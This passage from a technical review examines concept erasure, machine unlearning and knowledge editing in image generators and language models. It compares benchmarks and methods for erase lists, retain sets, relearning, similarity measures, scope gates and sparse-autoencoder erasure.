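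The overall balance between erasing and keeping may explain this. On the "horse" lists, the ten training coreferences have a total weight of 7.0 and the ten retained concepts have a total of 5.0. Setting every weight to 1 raises both totals to 10, which doubles the pressure to keep concepts but increases the pressure to erase by only 43%. Scaling down the whole retention term might therefore work about as well as rating each entry.

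When Xue and colleagues added noise to both sets of ratings, recognition of unseen coreferences rose by five or six percentage points, and doubling the noise added less than one more. When they added noise to one set and kept the other flat, recognition changed by no more than about two points, and in one case the erasure improved slightly. These differences are small compared with the range of 26% to 56% across the settings of M and N.

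The ratings may not contain much information. The 15 coreferences for "horse" and the 15 for "bat" have exactly the same ratings in the same order, so ChatGPT-o1 may have been rating positions in a list more than the expressions themselves.

The test also leaves out the more serious mistake of putting a concept on the wrong list. It changes the weights but not the lists, so "equine" stays on the erase list in every version. In the worked example, even the lowest rating left zebras partly erased. An edit that tolerates noisy ratings may still do badly with a misplaced concept. A better test would move a few concepts from one list to the other and measure the damage.

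### Erasure weakens with distance from the target

Two benchmarks from 2025 show that erasing a name often fails to remove everything it covers, so lists are still needed. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tested six methods on 79 everyday objects. It combined each object with sizes, colours and materials to make 63 variants, such as "small red wooden cup", all of which should disappear when the object does. CLIP recognised the object in 92.70% of images for these prompts before the edits and in 23–34% afterwards, depending on the method.

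Failures to erase increased with distance from the target, whether measured by CLIP similarity or by the number of added attributes. Models edited to erase "bird", for example, still produced red birds. The same edit could also damage concepts that should have survived, and this damage was worst close to the target.

Erasing a whole category worked even less well. After Saha and colleagues erased "vehicle", "animal", "food" or "furniture", prompts for members such as "car" still produced something in the category at least 87% of the time with every method. Some of their other categories are less convincing because they treat association as membership, counting a stop sign as a member of "outdoor" and a teddy bear as a member of "indoor". If a generator still draws stop signs after "outdoor" is erased, that is arguably not a failure of the erasure.

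*Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar decline over shorter distances. Across ten object targets, CLIP still recognised 24.5% of the images generated from the erased names after ESD, but 50.5% of those generated from paraphrases. With MACE, the figures were 15.6% and 37.7%. The paraphrases for "cat" include "kitten" and "tabby", so this test also mixes coreferences with members. Erasing the paraphrases along with the target removed the target more effectively and made images of related concepts cleaner, with a quality score of 78.3 compared with 71.9 for erasing the target alone.

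Even with a complete list, erasure can fail, depending on how the editor uses the list. When Saha and colleagues erased all the variants of "couch" or "teddy bear" at once, the generators still produced couches and teddy bears. Erasing the variants one after another worked much better. CRCE's results suggest something similar. When Xue and colleagues picked new entries at each step, 26.31% of unseen coreferences remained recognisable, compared with 32.21% when they used one fixed selection throughout.

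Some editors may not need a list of the different phrases that refer to the same concept. *SHIFT* (2026) steers a generator's internal activity away from a concept while it makes an image. With a direction calculated for "Snoopy" alone, the average CLIP score for Snoopy fell from 28.01 to 14.38 when the prompt named him. It also fell from 24.55 to 17.01 for "Charlie Brown's dog", from 25.43 to 16.68 for "the Peanuts dog" and from 22.40 to 14.15 for "Schulz's beagle character". The generator had presumably connected these descriptions with Snoopy, so steering away from him affected them too. Snoopy is an easy case, though, because each description includes a name that nearly identifies him.

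## Deciding which neighbours to protect

An edit can cover every expression for its target and still damage knowledge it was meant to leave unchanged. A retain set can hold only a small sample of what a model knows, so developers usually fill it with the target's neighbours. A neighbour can be a concept related in meaning, as the actress Emma Watson is to J. K. Rowling, or a concept that erasing the target is likely to harm. A retain set needs the concepts likely to be harmed, but a helper model that lists related concepts chooses them by meaning.

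In image generators, the concepts a helper model considers similar to the target are often the ones that erasing the target damages. Erasing the English springer mostly damaged other dogs, and SELECT relies on this pattern when it protects the target's siblings. In a language model, the damage can also reach unrelated concepts, because unlearning trains the model on whole questions, including their wording. For example, a developer who wants a chatbot to forget J. K. Rowling might include "When was J. K. Rowling born?" in the forget set. A helper might list other novelists and the actors from the Harry Potter films as neighbours, but it would have no reason to list Nelson Mandela. Yet "When was Nelson Mandela born?" is the same question with a different name, so suppressing the answer about Rowling may also weaken the answer about Mandela.

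### Related people and similar questions

Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, tested whether this happens. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget ten public figures, using 150 questions that GPT-4o wrote from Wikipedia. They then measured the damage to three other sets of questions:

- Same profession: questions about people such as Mark Twain, a writer like Rowling.
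- Linked people: questions about people such as Emma Watson, whose Wikipedia page and the target's page link to each other.
- Same question form: questions worded like those in the forget set, but about subjects from neither of the other sets.

To compare wording, GPT-4o replaced names, dates and titles with {X}. Chang and Lee then calculated the Levenshtein similarity of each pair of questions:

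similarity = 1 − (single-character edits needed to turn one into the other) / (length of the longer one)

Both birth-date questions become "When was {X} born?", so their similarity is 1. Changing this to "Where was {X} born?", which has 19 characters, takes two edits, so the similarity is 1 − 2/19 ≈ 0.89. Questions with a similarity of at least 0.75 counted as having the same form, and those in the other two sets had to score 0.4 or less against the forget set. Chang and Lee call this syntactic similarity, although it compares letters rather than grammar. "When was {X} founded?" meets the 0.75 threshold with a score of 0.76, while "When did {X} die?" scores only 0.61.

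They tried four unlearning methods and tuned each to forget roughly the same amount. Two of them were gradient ascent and training on refusals. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is a gentler version of gradient ascent, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) teaches the model to prefer a refusal to the original answer. The score for each set averages four measures of answer quality, including word overlap and the probability of the right answer. It fell by these percentages:

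| Method | Linked people | Same profession | Same question form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42.3 | 42.9 | 51.3 |
| NPO | 42.8 | 42.8 | 51.9 |
| Refusal training | 72.1 | 73.9 | 77.4 |
| DPO | 76.0 | 70.0 | 82.5 |

Questions with the same form as the forget set lost the most under every method, 3 to 9 points more than the next worst set. The pattern also held when Chang and Lee changed the training settings. Questions that also had a related subject lost even more, so the subject probably matters too. It is hard to tell how much, because the comparison includes no questions that differ from the forget set in both form and subject. Some of the 42% may be general damage.

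A second test used TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. Chang and Lee write that questions with the same form again suffered most, but their published scores imply that questions about other authors lost more under three of the four methods. Under gradient ascent, for example, the losses were 41.9% for questions about other authors and 35.2% for questions with the same form. Either the table or the text must contain an error. Each set also had only 34 questions, so the evidence that questions with the same form suffer most comes mainly from the test on real people.

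### Is it really the wording?

To test whether shared wording caused the extra damage, Chang and Lee had GPT-4o paraphrase each question three times and tested the edited models again. Under gradient ascent, the set that had originally shared the form of the forget set lost 55.8%, compared with 49.3% for the others. Paraphrasing narrowed the gap from about nine points to six or seven.

A likely reason is that two birth-date questions ask for the same kind of fact as well as sharing wording, and a paraphrase such as "What is Mandela's date of birth?" still asks for that kind of fact. The questions are therefore close in meaning, though their subjects are not. A helper that compares only subjects would miss this similarity.

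Chang and Lee also compared different kinds of subject while keeping the question form similar. The forgotten subjects were all people, but under gradient ascent questions about other people lost 51%, while questions about companies, products, creative works and fictional characters lost 79–84%. This counts against closeness of subject as the main cause. However, the unedited model also scored lower on the non-human subjects (0.58–0.66, compared with 0.77 for people), so those answers may just have been more fragile, like the bell cote in the image generator.

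### Protecting questions with the same form

Chang and Lee next used each set as the retain set, holding back no method or measure from the earlier comparison. They tried two ways of protecting it: ordinary training on the right answers, and a penalty for changing the model's predictions. The table gives the percentage fall in each score, averaged over the four unlearning methods:

| Protection | Retain set | Linked people | Same profession | Same question form |
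|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 58.3 | 57.4 | 65.8 |
| Training on answers | Linked people | 50.2 | 50.1 | 61.0 |
| Training on answers | Same profession | 57.3 | 55.1 | 61.9 |
| Training on answers | Same question form | 53.7 | 50.2 | 46.8 |
| Penalty for change | Linked people | 59.6 | 62.0 | 67.4 |
| Penalty for change | Same profession | 59.4 | 62.1 | 63.9 |
| Penalty for change | Same question form | 53.8 | 53.7 | 58.3 |

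Protecting questions with the same form helped those questions most. It also protected related people about as well as the other retain sets did, or better. A helper would normally produce retain sets of linked people or people in the same profession, but with the penalty, these did no better on average than having no retain set.

The gains varied a lot by method, and most of the average gain came from gradient ascent and DPO. When Chang and Lee combined NPO with training on answers, questions with the same form scored 0.374 with their own retain set and 0.370 with no protection.

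### How similar questions bring back a forgotten answer

Question form also affects whether forgetting lasts. Further training on harmless data can make an edited model recover what it had forgotten, which researchers call benign relearning. In an earlier benchmark, BLUR, models recovered the most after training on data about the same topic. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, point out that BLUR's datasets differed in size, so some models received more training than others. When they trained on every dataset for the same number of steps and recorded the highest recovery, most of the advantage of related topics disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, even "Lorem ipsum" filler text restored about as much as passages about Harry Potter.

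They then separated topic from form using TOFU. They made a model forget ten invented authors, including their full names. One relearning set contained other questions about the same authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. The other contained questions about the full names of different authors, in nearly the same words as the forgotten questions. Its average Levenshtein similarity to those questions was 0.4513, compared with 0.2349 for the set about the same authors.

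After 50 steps of gradient ascent, further training on the same authors did not bring their names back as answers, even though the training text contained the names. Training on name questions about other authors restored them after a few steps. Both training sets concern invented authors, so the second still has something in common with the target, but much less than the first.

Yoon and colleagues trace this to the phrases that answers share. An answer such as "The full name of the author is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti" contains a common template and a name. They found that unlearning suppressed the template more than the name. Training on similar answers about other people restores the template, and the name comes back with it. The same process could explain the damage to the answer about Mandela's birth date, since suppressing the template in one person's answer suppresses it in everyone's.

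The retain set that worked best for Chang and Lee carries a risk, because its questions are the kind that can restore a forgotten answer. Their edited models still met the forgetting requirement, but Chang and Lee had tuned the training to meet it and did not test whether the answers came back later.

Varying the forget set may be a better solution. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase the forgotten questions in many ways before unlearning, which reduced their similarity to the relearning questions from 0.4513 to 0.2241. After 50 steps of unlearning on the varied questions, the names no longer returned. Although GPT-4o listed no neighbours to protect, the edit also damaged them less, and the average score on the retained authors rose from 0.161 to 0.313.

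### Evidence that meaning still matters

Image classifiers are a useful comparison because testing them involves no question wording. In *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) compared edited classifiers with classifiers retrained without the forgotten images. This separates unnecessary damage from changes that any real deletion would cause. When they deleted the handwritten digit 9, accuracy fell most for the digits whose representations were closest to that of 9.

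They also derived the effect for gradient ascent in a simplified linear model. If f is the representation of a forgotten example and q that of a retained one, the extra squared error on the retained example is approximately:

extra error = c × (q · f)²

The constant c is the same for every retained example. If both representations have length 1, the product q · f is their cosine similarity. An example with a similarity of 0.9 is therefore harmed nine times as much as one with a similarity of 0.3, because 0.9² is nine times 0.3².

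Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, warn that average scores can hide such damage. They divide the retain set into an adjacent part, such as the other classes in the target's broad category, and a remote part. They first erase the target while protecting the remote part, then repair the adjacent part. With a standard repair method, the model began to recognise some of the forgotten images again. Its average error on the forgotten images stayed constant only because its errors grew on those least like the adjacent ones. Protecting the closest neighbours can therefore undo part of the edit. To avoid this, they keep the whole distribution of errors on the forget set nearly fixed, as well as the average.

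The strongest causal evidence comes from language models. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) found, by varying the data, that unlearning works less well when the forget and retain sets overlap more in the model's embedding space. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, varied the model instead and kept the data fixed. They trained six small models on the same Wikipedia articles and, for a different share of each model's training, used a method that pushed biology into its own part of the network.

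When models forgot the same amount of biology, those that kept biology most separate lost about a quarter as much on other subjects under two unlearning methods. Under a third method they lost about three quarters as much, and the error ranges overlapped. The training may also have changed other properties of the models. The models learned from articles, so the result does not depend on similar questions. Losses were larger in medicine, chemistry and earth science, which no method protected, than in subjects further from biology.

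### Measuring both effects in one test

Peleg and colleagues tested meaning and question form together in SUITE, the evaluation that includes their Challenger questions. SUITE has 16 tiers of topics, ordered from closest to the forgotten subject to most distant. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the tiers and the researchers checked them. Questions in the closest tier are about other facts on the same subject, such as the year of the Challenger shuttle's first flight. Separate questions have the same form as a forgotten question ("How many seconds after the starting gun did Usain Bolt finish the 100m?") or share a word with it (the depth of the Challenger Deep).

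In one experiment the retain set covered only the nearby topics in tiers 1 to 5, so none of the categories below had direct protection. The figures are percentages of correct answers after a small Llama model had forgotten the Challenger disaster:

| Method | Closest tier | Same form, unrelated subject | Distant topics (tiers 6–15) | Shared word | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 44.0 | 36.0 | 47.6 | 70.0 | 86.0 |
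| GradDiff | 0.0 | 6.0 | 18.8 | 42.0 | 64.0 |
| NPO | 16.0 | 26.0 | 38.0 | 58.0 | 85.0 |
| PDU | 12.0 | 20.0 | 34.0 | 64.0 | 87.0 |
| JensUn | 0.0 | 24.0 | 43.2 | 64.0 | 88.0 |
| RMU | 0.0 | 34.0 | 44.8 | 56.0 | 84.0 |
| JensUn++ | 0.0 | 36.0 | 43.2 | 70.0 | 87.0 |

Scores fell most by far in the closest tier. Under the first four methods, questions with the same form lost a larger share of their score than distant topics did. With PDU, for example, they lost 44% and distant topics lost 29%. RMU and JensUn++, the researchers' own method, lowered scores on same-form questions only slightly. Some categories are small, and the closest tier seems to have only 25 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

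These results largely agree with Chang and Lee's, though their related people were different from the ones the model forgot, whereas SUITE's closest tier concerns the same shuttle. Facts about the same subject seem most at risk, followed by questions with the same form, then merely related subjects. How much the form matters depends on the unlearning method, and probably on how repetitive the forget set is.

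The closest tier was still hard to protect even when the retain set included it. Peleg and colleagues had the same Llama model forget four topics in turn, using their full training data. The average score on the closest tiers fell from 44.0% to 38.7% with JensUn++ and to between 17.3% and 30.7% with the other methods.

Shared words can matter, even down to their capitalisation. RMU, which pushes the model's internal activity on the forget set in a random direction, disrupted answers to questions containing "Challenger" but not "challenger". A helper that judges similarity by meaning would be unlikely to predict this difference.

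### Comparing gradients

A developer can measure closeness in the model that will be edited, for example by comparing gradients, rather than guess which of these similarities matters. The gradient of an example is a list with one number for each weight, showing how the model's error on that example would change if the weight changed. If g(f) is the gradient for a forgotten example and g(q) is the gradient for a retained one, their similarity is cos(g(f), g(q)), using the same cosine formula as for embeddings.

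This predicts damage fairly directly. A small gradient ascent step of size η changes the weights by η × g(f), which changes the error on the retained example by about:

η × [g(f) · g(q)]

Suppose the model has two weights and the gradient for Rowling's birth date is (3, 4). If the gradient for Mandela's is (4, 3), the dot product is 24, and a step of 0.01 raises the error on Mandela by about 0.24. If the gradient for a question about Mark Twain is (4, −3), the dot product is zero, and the step does not immediately raise the error on that question. Cosine similarity ignores the gradients' lengths, so it measures damage less exactly than the dot product does.

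In Yoon and colleagues' experiment, the name questions about other authors had gradients much closer to those of the forgotten questions than other questions about those authors did. In a related result, Chang and Lee reported that gradients grew faster during gradient ascent for questions with the same form.

Computing an example's gradient requires a forward pass, which produces the model's prediction, and a backward pass, which produces the gradient. Together they take roughly three times as much computation as the forward pass alone. One full gradient for a model with eight billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per number. A developer can save storage by computing the average gradient of the forget set once, comparing each retained example's gradient with it and then discarding that example's gradient. But this comparison predicts the edit's effect only for small steps, and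 the gradients change as the edit proceeds.

### Comparing representations

It is cheaper to compare representations, the lists of numbers that a model produces internally as it processes a text. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should LLMs Forget*, used this approach in a method called adaptive neighbourhood sampling. They measured how far each retained example was from the forget set inside the model and found that closer examples suffered more damage. Their distance for an example with representation h is:

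distance = √[(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)]

Here μ is the average representation of the forget set, and Σ describes how much the forget set varies in each direction. This is the Mahalanobis distance, which gives less weight to differences in directions where the forget set varies a lot. If two coordinates vary independently, with standard deviations of 4 and 0.5, a difference of 2 counts as 0.5 along the first and 4 along the second.

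The method ranks the retained examples from closest to most distant and gives each one a sampling weight:

weight = 1 + β × max(0, 1 − rank / K)

K is the number of examples that get extra protection. With K = 100 and β = 3, the 50th closest example has a weight of 2.5, so it appears in training 2.5 times as often as an example outside the closest 100. Using ranks means the developer doesn't need to choose a distance threshold.

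Xu and colleagues tested this on questions about real people. Adding the sampling to the rest of their method raised the score on neighbouring knowledge from 61.6 to 67.7 with one training algorithm and from 65.3 to 71.1 with another, while forgetting hardly changed. The unedited model had scored 87.6, so most of the loss in neighbouring knowledge remained.

Measuring the distances takes a single forward pass over the retain set before the main training starts. The ranking barely changed during training, so the distances didn't need to be measured again. The full method, which has other components, took 1.43 minutes per training step, compared with 1.40 for the method it builds on.

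They chose the Mahalanobis distance over straight-line and cosine distance because it was best at telling forgotten examples from retained ones. That doesn't show it is best at predicting damage. They also didn't compare their sampling with a helper's list or with questions chosen for their form.

### When the context is the neighbour

An edited model can also fail to answer a harmless question because of the text around it. Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RA²*, asked edited models which pigment makes plants green. A model that had unlearned hazardous biology with RMU answered correctly, but it produced gibberish when the same question followed a preface containing words such as "biosecurity". A list of concepts close to hazardous biology would probably not include chlorophyll, and protecting the plain question would not have revealed the problem.

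Ling and colleagues call a model's ability to answer such questions its forget-adjacent utility. Their method, retain-anchored attraction, tries to preserve it by changing where the edit sends the forgotten material. RMU's random direction can produce representations that later parts of the network are unable to use. Retain-anchored attraction instead moves the representations of hazardous text towards nearby representations of ordinary text. For a representation v, the destination is a weighted average of the k nearest stored representations r:

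destination = Σ w(j) × r(j), where w(j) is proportional to exp(−distance(v, r(j)) / τ)

The weights add up to 1, and a smaller τ gives more weight to the nearest stored representation. These representations serve as anchors, but they come from the edited model's own processing of the retain set, so no helper is needed to identify them.

On an ordinary general knowledge test, the new method scored 56.6% and RMU 56.4%. When a question about hazardous knowledge came before each test question, the new method scored 43.0% and RMU 29.4%, which is close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

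### When a helper's list is good enough

A helper's list can reasonably replace measurement when the target is a distinct subject and the damage mostly follows similarity in meaning, as it does among dog breeds in an image generator. Even then, the list should include other facts about the target's own subject as well as related subjects, because SUITE found the greatest damage to facts about the same subject.

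The helper misses many neighbours because of how it is prompted. When Chang and Lee gave GPT-4o the masked wording, it produced their questions with the same form. A developer can therefore show the helper the forget set and ask for questions that share its form, its words or the kind of fact it asks for, as well as its topic. Helpers that write sibling lists for evaluation need the same instructions.

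Measuring the edited model directly makes more sense when the forget set repeats a few templates, when the target shares a name with other things, or when mistakes among close neighbours would be serious. If the developer already has a large collection of retained examples, ranking them by representation takes only one forward pass, which may be less work than writing a good list. Gradients are better suited to checking a shortlist. Peleg and colleagues also suggest using the model that will be edited to find related topics. They used a different model for SUITE only because they were testing several.

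Someone who knows the purpose of an edit has to decide which neighbours to protect, because measurement can't settle it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UIPE*, give the example of a patient called John, whose diabetes a model should forget. If the model retains the fact that he needs regular insulin injections, it can still infer the diagnosis. They argue that the two facts have similar gradients, so forgetting one partly removes the other, and their method deliberately strengthens this effect. Adaptive neighbourhood sampling would instead protect the insulin fact if someone had put it in the retain set.

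## Deciding when an edit applies and which internal features it changes

Anchors, erase lists and retain sets all have to be ready before an edit begins. A developer can postpone part of this work by storing the new fact separately and leaving the model's weights unchanged. A helper model then decides whether the fact applies to each question as it arrives, usually with nobody checking its decisions. Other methods change the weights directly, but they require first judging which of the model's internal features represent the target.

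### A stored edit and a gate

*Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) introduced a design that many later editing methods follow. Its system, SERAC, stores edits as text in a memory. A small scope classifier estimates the probability that a new question falls under each stored edit. If the highest probability is at least 0.5, a second small model, called the counterfactual model, takes the question and that edit as input and produces the answer. Otherwise the original model answers.

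The faster version of the classifier turns the question and the edit into embeddings and calculates:

probability = exp(−distance²)

A probability of 0.5 corresponds to a distance of about 0.83. Suppose a developer stores the edit "The twin city of Pittsburgh is Lyon". The last two prompts below come from Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing*, and the distances are invented:

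| Prompt | Distance | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Name the twin city of Pittsburgh" | 0.3 | 0.91 | Correct match: the answer is Lyon |
| "Pittsburgh is a twin city of" | 0.9 | 0.44 | Missed paraphrase: the old answer remains |
| "The twin city of Portsmouth is" | 0.6 | 0.70 | False match: Portsmouth may get Lyon too |

No threshold works here, because the wrong city, Portsmouth, is closer to the edit than the paraphrase is. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would catch the paraphrase but still let Portsmouth through, while raising it to 0.75 would exclude Portsmouth but still miss the paraphrase. *SAKE* (2025) found the usual compromise, in which a wider threshold covered more paraphrases but also changed more answers that should have stayed the same.

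The counterfactual model rarely answers correctly after a false match, because it learned only from questions to which the edit applied. When Mitchell and colleagues gave it questions that merely resembled an edit, it answered 4.2% of them correctly.

On the harder question-answering test, SERAC's classifier correctly rejected 96.7% of the questions that resembled an edit but fell outside its scope. It recognised 98.5% of simple rephrasings and 85.5% of questions that required some inference, such as a true-or-false question about the edited fact. The counterfactual model correctly answered 98.7% of the inference questions it received, so the classifier caused most of the errors on them.

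In a fact-checking test, the classifier rejected only 70.6% of the look-alike claims. Many of these claims differ only in a number, such as 105,000 versus 111,000 coronavirus deaths, and one embedding per sentence may not preserve the difference. A slower classifier that reads the edit and the claim together reduced the share of wrongly changed answers from 24.7% to 7.4%.

An existing embedding model also influenced what the classifier learned. Mitchell and colleagues used it to find the look-alike training questions for the question-answering test. If the embedding model places two confusable questions far apart, the classifier is not trained to tell them apart.

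### When wording outweighs meaning

Some later editors, such as GRACE (unrelated to the image method of the same name) and MELO, don't use a separate trained classifier. They store the edited model's own internal representation of each edit and apply the edit to any prompt whose representation is close enough. However, Rizwan and colleagues found that these representations depend too much on wording.

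Researchers took prompts from CounterFact, a benchmark of invented changes to facts, and compared each edit with a paraphrase and with an irrelevant prompt that shared many of its words. In the second layer of each model, the irrelevant prompt was closer to the edit than the paraphrase was in 46% of cases for T5-small, 11% for Llama-2-7B and 10% for GPT2-XL. The researchers chose this layer because wording had less influence there than in the middle layers.

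Their repair, PENME, passes the representations through a small extra network. Training pulls paraphrases towards the edit and pushes irrelevant prompts away. Afterwards the irrelevant prompt was closer in 6.4% of cases for T5-small, 2.8% for GPT2-XL and none for Llama. With 2,000 edits to Llama, the results were:

| Editor | Paraphrases that got the new answer (%) | Irrelevant prompts with unchanged answers (%) |
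|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 0.2 | 99.7 |
| SERAC | 65.1 | 37.2 |
| PENME | 90.6 | 86.9 |

GRACE avoids false matches by using a distance so short that almost nothing except the original prompt qualifies. SERAC did far worse than in its first tests, probably because a gate's accuracy depends heavily on the questions used to train and test it.

PENME had trained on the edits used to test it. When the researchers froze the extra network and added new edits from CounterFact, PENME still detected 81.8% of paraphrases and left 87.1% of unrelated answers unchanged. On another benchmark, zsRE, the figures were 79.2% and 71.6%, but both were above 96% when PENME trained on the zsRE edits.

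A better embedding model solves only part of the problem. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) tested embedding models trained to recognise sentences with the same meaning. These models separated paraphrases from prompts with a different name almost perfectly, but they struggled when the name stayed the same and only an attribute (such as a colour) or a relation (such as who did what to whom) changed. A gate built on them could probably tell Pittsburgh from Portsmouth, but it might confuse a question about Pittsburgh's twin city with one about its mayor.

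### Same subject, different question

Zhang and Huang (2026), in *When to Write and When to Suppress*, compared several simple rules for deciding whether a question should receive a stored edit. The table gives the percentage of off-target questions that each rule correctly kept away from the edits:

| Rule | CounterFact | zsRE |
|---|---|---|
| The question names the edited subject | 98 | 0 |
| The question names the subject and shares words for the relation | – | 91 |
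| The embeddings are similar | 49 | 90 |
| A small network trained on word overlap accepts the question | 98.5 | – |

Differences in the off-target questions explain most of the contrast. In CounterFact, these questions usually concern a different subject, so checking the subject's name is enough to rule them out. In zsRE, they often ask something else about the same subject, and checking the name lets those through. Zhang and Huang chose the best rule for each benchmark separately, but a chatbot's users will ask both kinds of question.

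As a second safeguard, they added two small sets of extra weights. One promotes the new answer when the gate selects an edit, and the other restores the old answer when it does not. With these weights, Llama still preferred the old answer on 88% of off-target questions in zsRE, up from 76% when the selected edits were only inserted into the prompt.

*ALOE* (Li, Xu and Xu, 2026) builds a gate into the model's weights for each edit. It trains the gates with paraphrases and with other questions about the same subject. During development, a randomly chosen paraphrase scored higher than a randomly chosen off-target question 99.8% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the model's unprocessed representations. The finished editor left at least 98.1% of off-target answers unchanged on every model and benchmark.

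But only 21.7–47.2% of rephrased questions received the new answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average gate opened to 0.860 for the original request and to 0.057 for a rephrasing. The thresholds explain little of this, since setting them only slightly reduced the share of successful rephrasings. The main cause is that the gates in the finished model rarely respond to rephrasings that differ much from the ones used in training. ALOE therefore makes few false matches but misses most rephrasings, which may be acceptable when a wrong change is worse than an outdated answer.

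Wording also affects what changes when an edit has no gate. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues edited a model with AlphaEdit, which changes the weights directly, and tested it on unrelated facts. The model's most likely next word changed for 56.6% of prompts worded like the edit and for 49.3% of prompts worded differently. Similar wording therefore increased the damage, but much of the damage must have another cause. In a cruder test, *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) added "not" to the edited statements, to the test questions or to both. The edited models gave nearly the same output in all the combinations.

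### Why a good score can hide a bad gate

A gate has to reject questions as well as accept them, but many tests measure only acceptance. Singh (2026), in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, took 1,689 questions from three benchmarks and tried three actions on each: reciting the stored edit, reasoning from retrieved evidence, and ignoring the edits. Ignoring the edits was never the only action that worked, because every question asked for the edited answer. A perfect gate therefore scored 78.74%, the same as a fixed rule that always used the stored information. When Singh withheld the relevant edit for half the questions, a perfect gate scored 4.2 percentage points higher than the fixed rule.

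Singh's conclusion that current benchmarks cannot measure the scope decision at all is too strong, because CounterFact supplies neighbouring prompts whose answers should not change. Zhang and Huang used 3,000 of them. Still, a high score for successful edits is no evidence that a gate can reject anything.

The same experiments show why raising a threshold may not help. On one benchmark, Singh's gate accepted about 18% of the questions it should have rejected. Raising the required confidence from 0.85 to 0.97 changed no decisions, because the gate's wrong matches already scored above 0.97. If the best match scores 0.99 and four unrelated edits score 0.98, the small gap between them is a more useful warning than the high score.

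### Finding a concept inside the weights

SERAC and similar editors leave the old knowledge in the model. This is acceptable for a correction, but not for dangerous or private information that somebody might extract from the weights. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) describes PISCES, a method intended to find and remove the parts of the weights that represent a concept.

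In each layer of a language model, a component called the MLP adds up thousands of fixed vectors stored in its weights:

output = Σ a(i) × v(i)

The vectors v stay the same for every text, and the text determines the numbers a. One vector often contributes to several concepts, so deleting a whole vector would remove too much. PISCES therefore uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rebuild the model's internal activity from a few features out of many thousands. The output is a sum of the weight vectors, so the autoencoder can also split those vectors into features.

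The next step is to decide which features belong to the target. PISCES combines each feature with the edited model's output weights to list the words that the feature makes more or less likely. To erase knowledge of Greek culture, the researchers picked "Greek", "Greece" and "Athens" from the most distinctive words in a text on the subject. A program added similar words and selected the features whose lists contained more than four of them. The researchers kept a feature with "Greek", "Greeks" and the German "griech", but rejected one that mixed "Greece" with "Italians" and "Egyptians". They also dropped any feature whose removal noticeably reduced general knowledge.

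Finally, PISCES edits the vectors in which a chosen feature is strong. Suppose the feature's maximum value in any vector is 2, and the developer sets the cut-off at half of that. PISCES edits a vector with a value of 1.6 but not one with 0.4. It replaces the 1.6 with a negative multiple of the maximum, such as −10 × 2 = −20, rather than with zero, and then rebuilds the vector from its features.

### What PISCES removed

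Gur-Arieh and colleagues erased 11 concepts, including Harry Potter, baseball and uranium, from two models. They compared PISCES with RMU and with Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), which uses the edited model as its own classifier. The figures are percentages of each unedited model's score. For the last column, they took text about the concept, filtered out sentences that might contain the test answers, and trained the edited models further on the rest.

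| Model | Method | Erased concept | Similar subjects | General knowledge | Erased concept after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 | 85.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 79.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 51.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 | 103.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |

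On Llama, PISCES and RMU are practically tied in the first three columns, with differences well within the margins of error. PISCES has a clear advantage in the last column, but even there more than half of the original accuracy came back. On Gemma, the editor MEMIT recovered about as little as PISCES, at 52.1%, but it also reduced general knowledge to 56.9%.

The results depended on the autoencoder, because PISCES can only erase a concept that the autoencoder has separated from others. Across the 11 concepts, accuracy on the erased concept tended to be lower when the selected features matched that concept closely, with a correlation of −0.72. PISCES did well with golf and baseball, for which the autoencoder had clear features, and worse with uranium, for which it did not. General knowledge also tended to fall as more features were selected, probably because each rebuilt vector contains a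 small error. Eleven concepts are too few to measure these relationships precisely.

### How reliable are automatic feature descriptions?

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes PISCES as choosing features by their automatic explanations. The procedure for Greek culture was only partly automatic, because people chose the first words and approved the final features. That is practical for 11 concepts, but a developer with hundreds would be tempted to use the feature descriptions that language models have already written for many autoencoders. The usual way to produce such a description is to show a language model some texts that activate the feature and ask what they have in common.

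These descriptions can be badly wrong. *SAEExplainer* (2026) examined a feature that Neuronpedia, a public website of feature descriptions, linked to web development instructions. Texts written to fit the description did not activate the feature, because it responded to the programming language Dart. Neuronpedia described another feature as third-person singular verbs, but it responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. A developer who relied on the first description to erase knowledge of web development would remove some knowledge of Dart and leave most of the target in place.

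It is hard to establish how common such errors are. *FADE* (2025) found many inaccurate Neuronpedia descriptions for Gemma Scope, the collection of autoencoders that PISCES used for Gemma. Descriptions were more likely to fail in larger autoencoders, whose features are narrower, so a slightly wrong description may miss the feature completely. Stronger language models wrote better descriptions.

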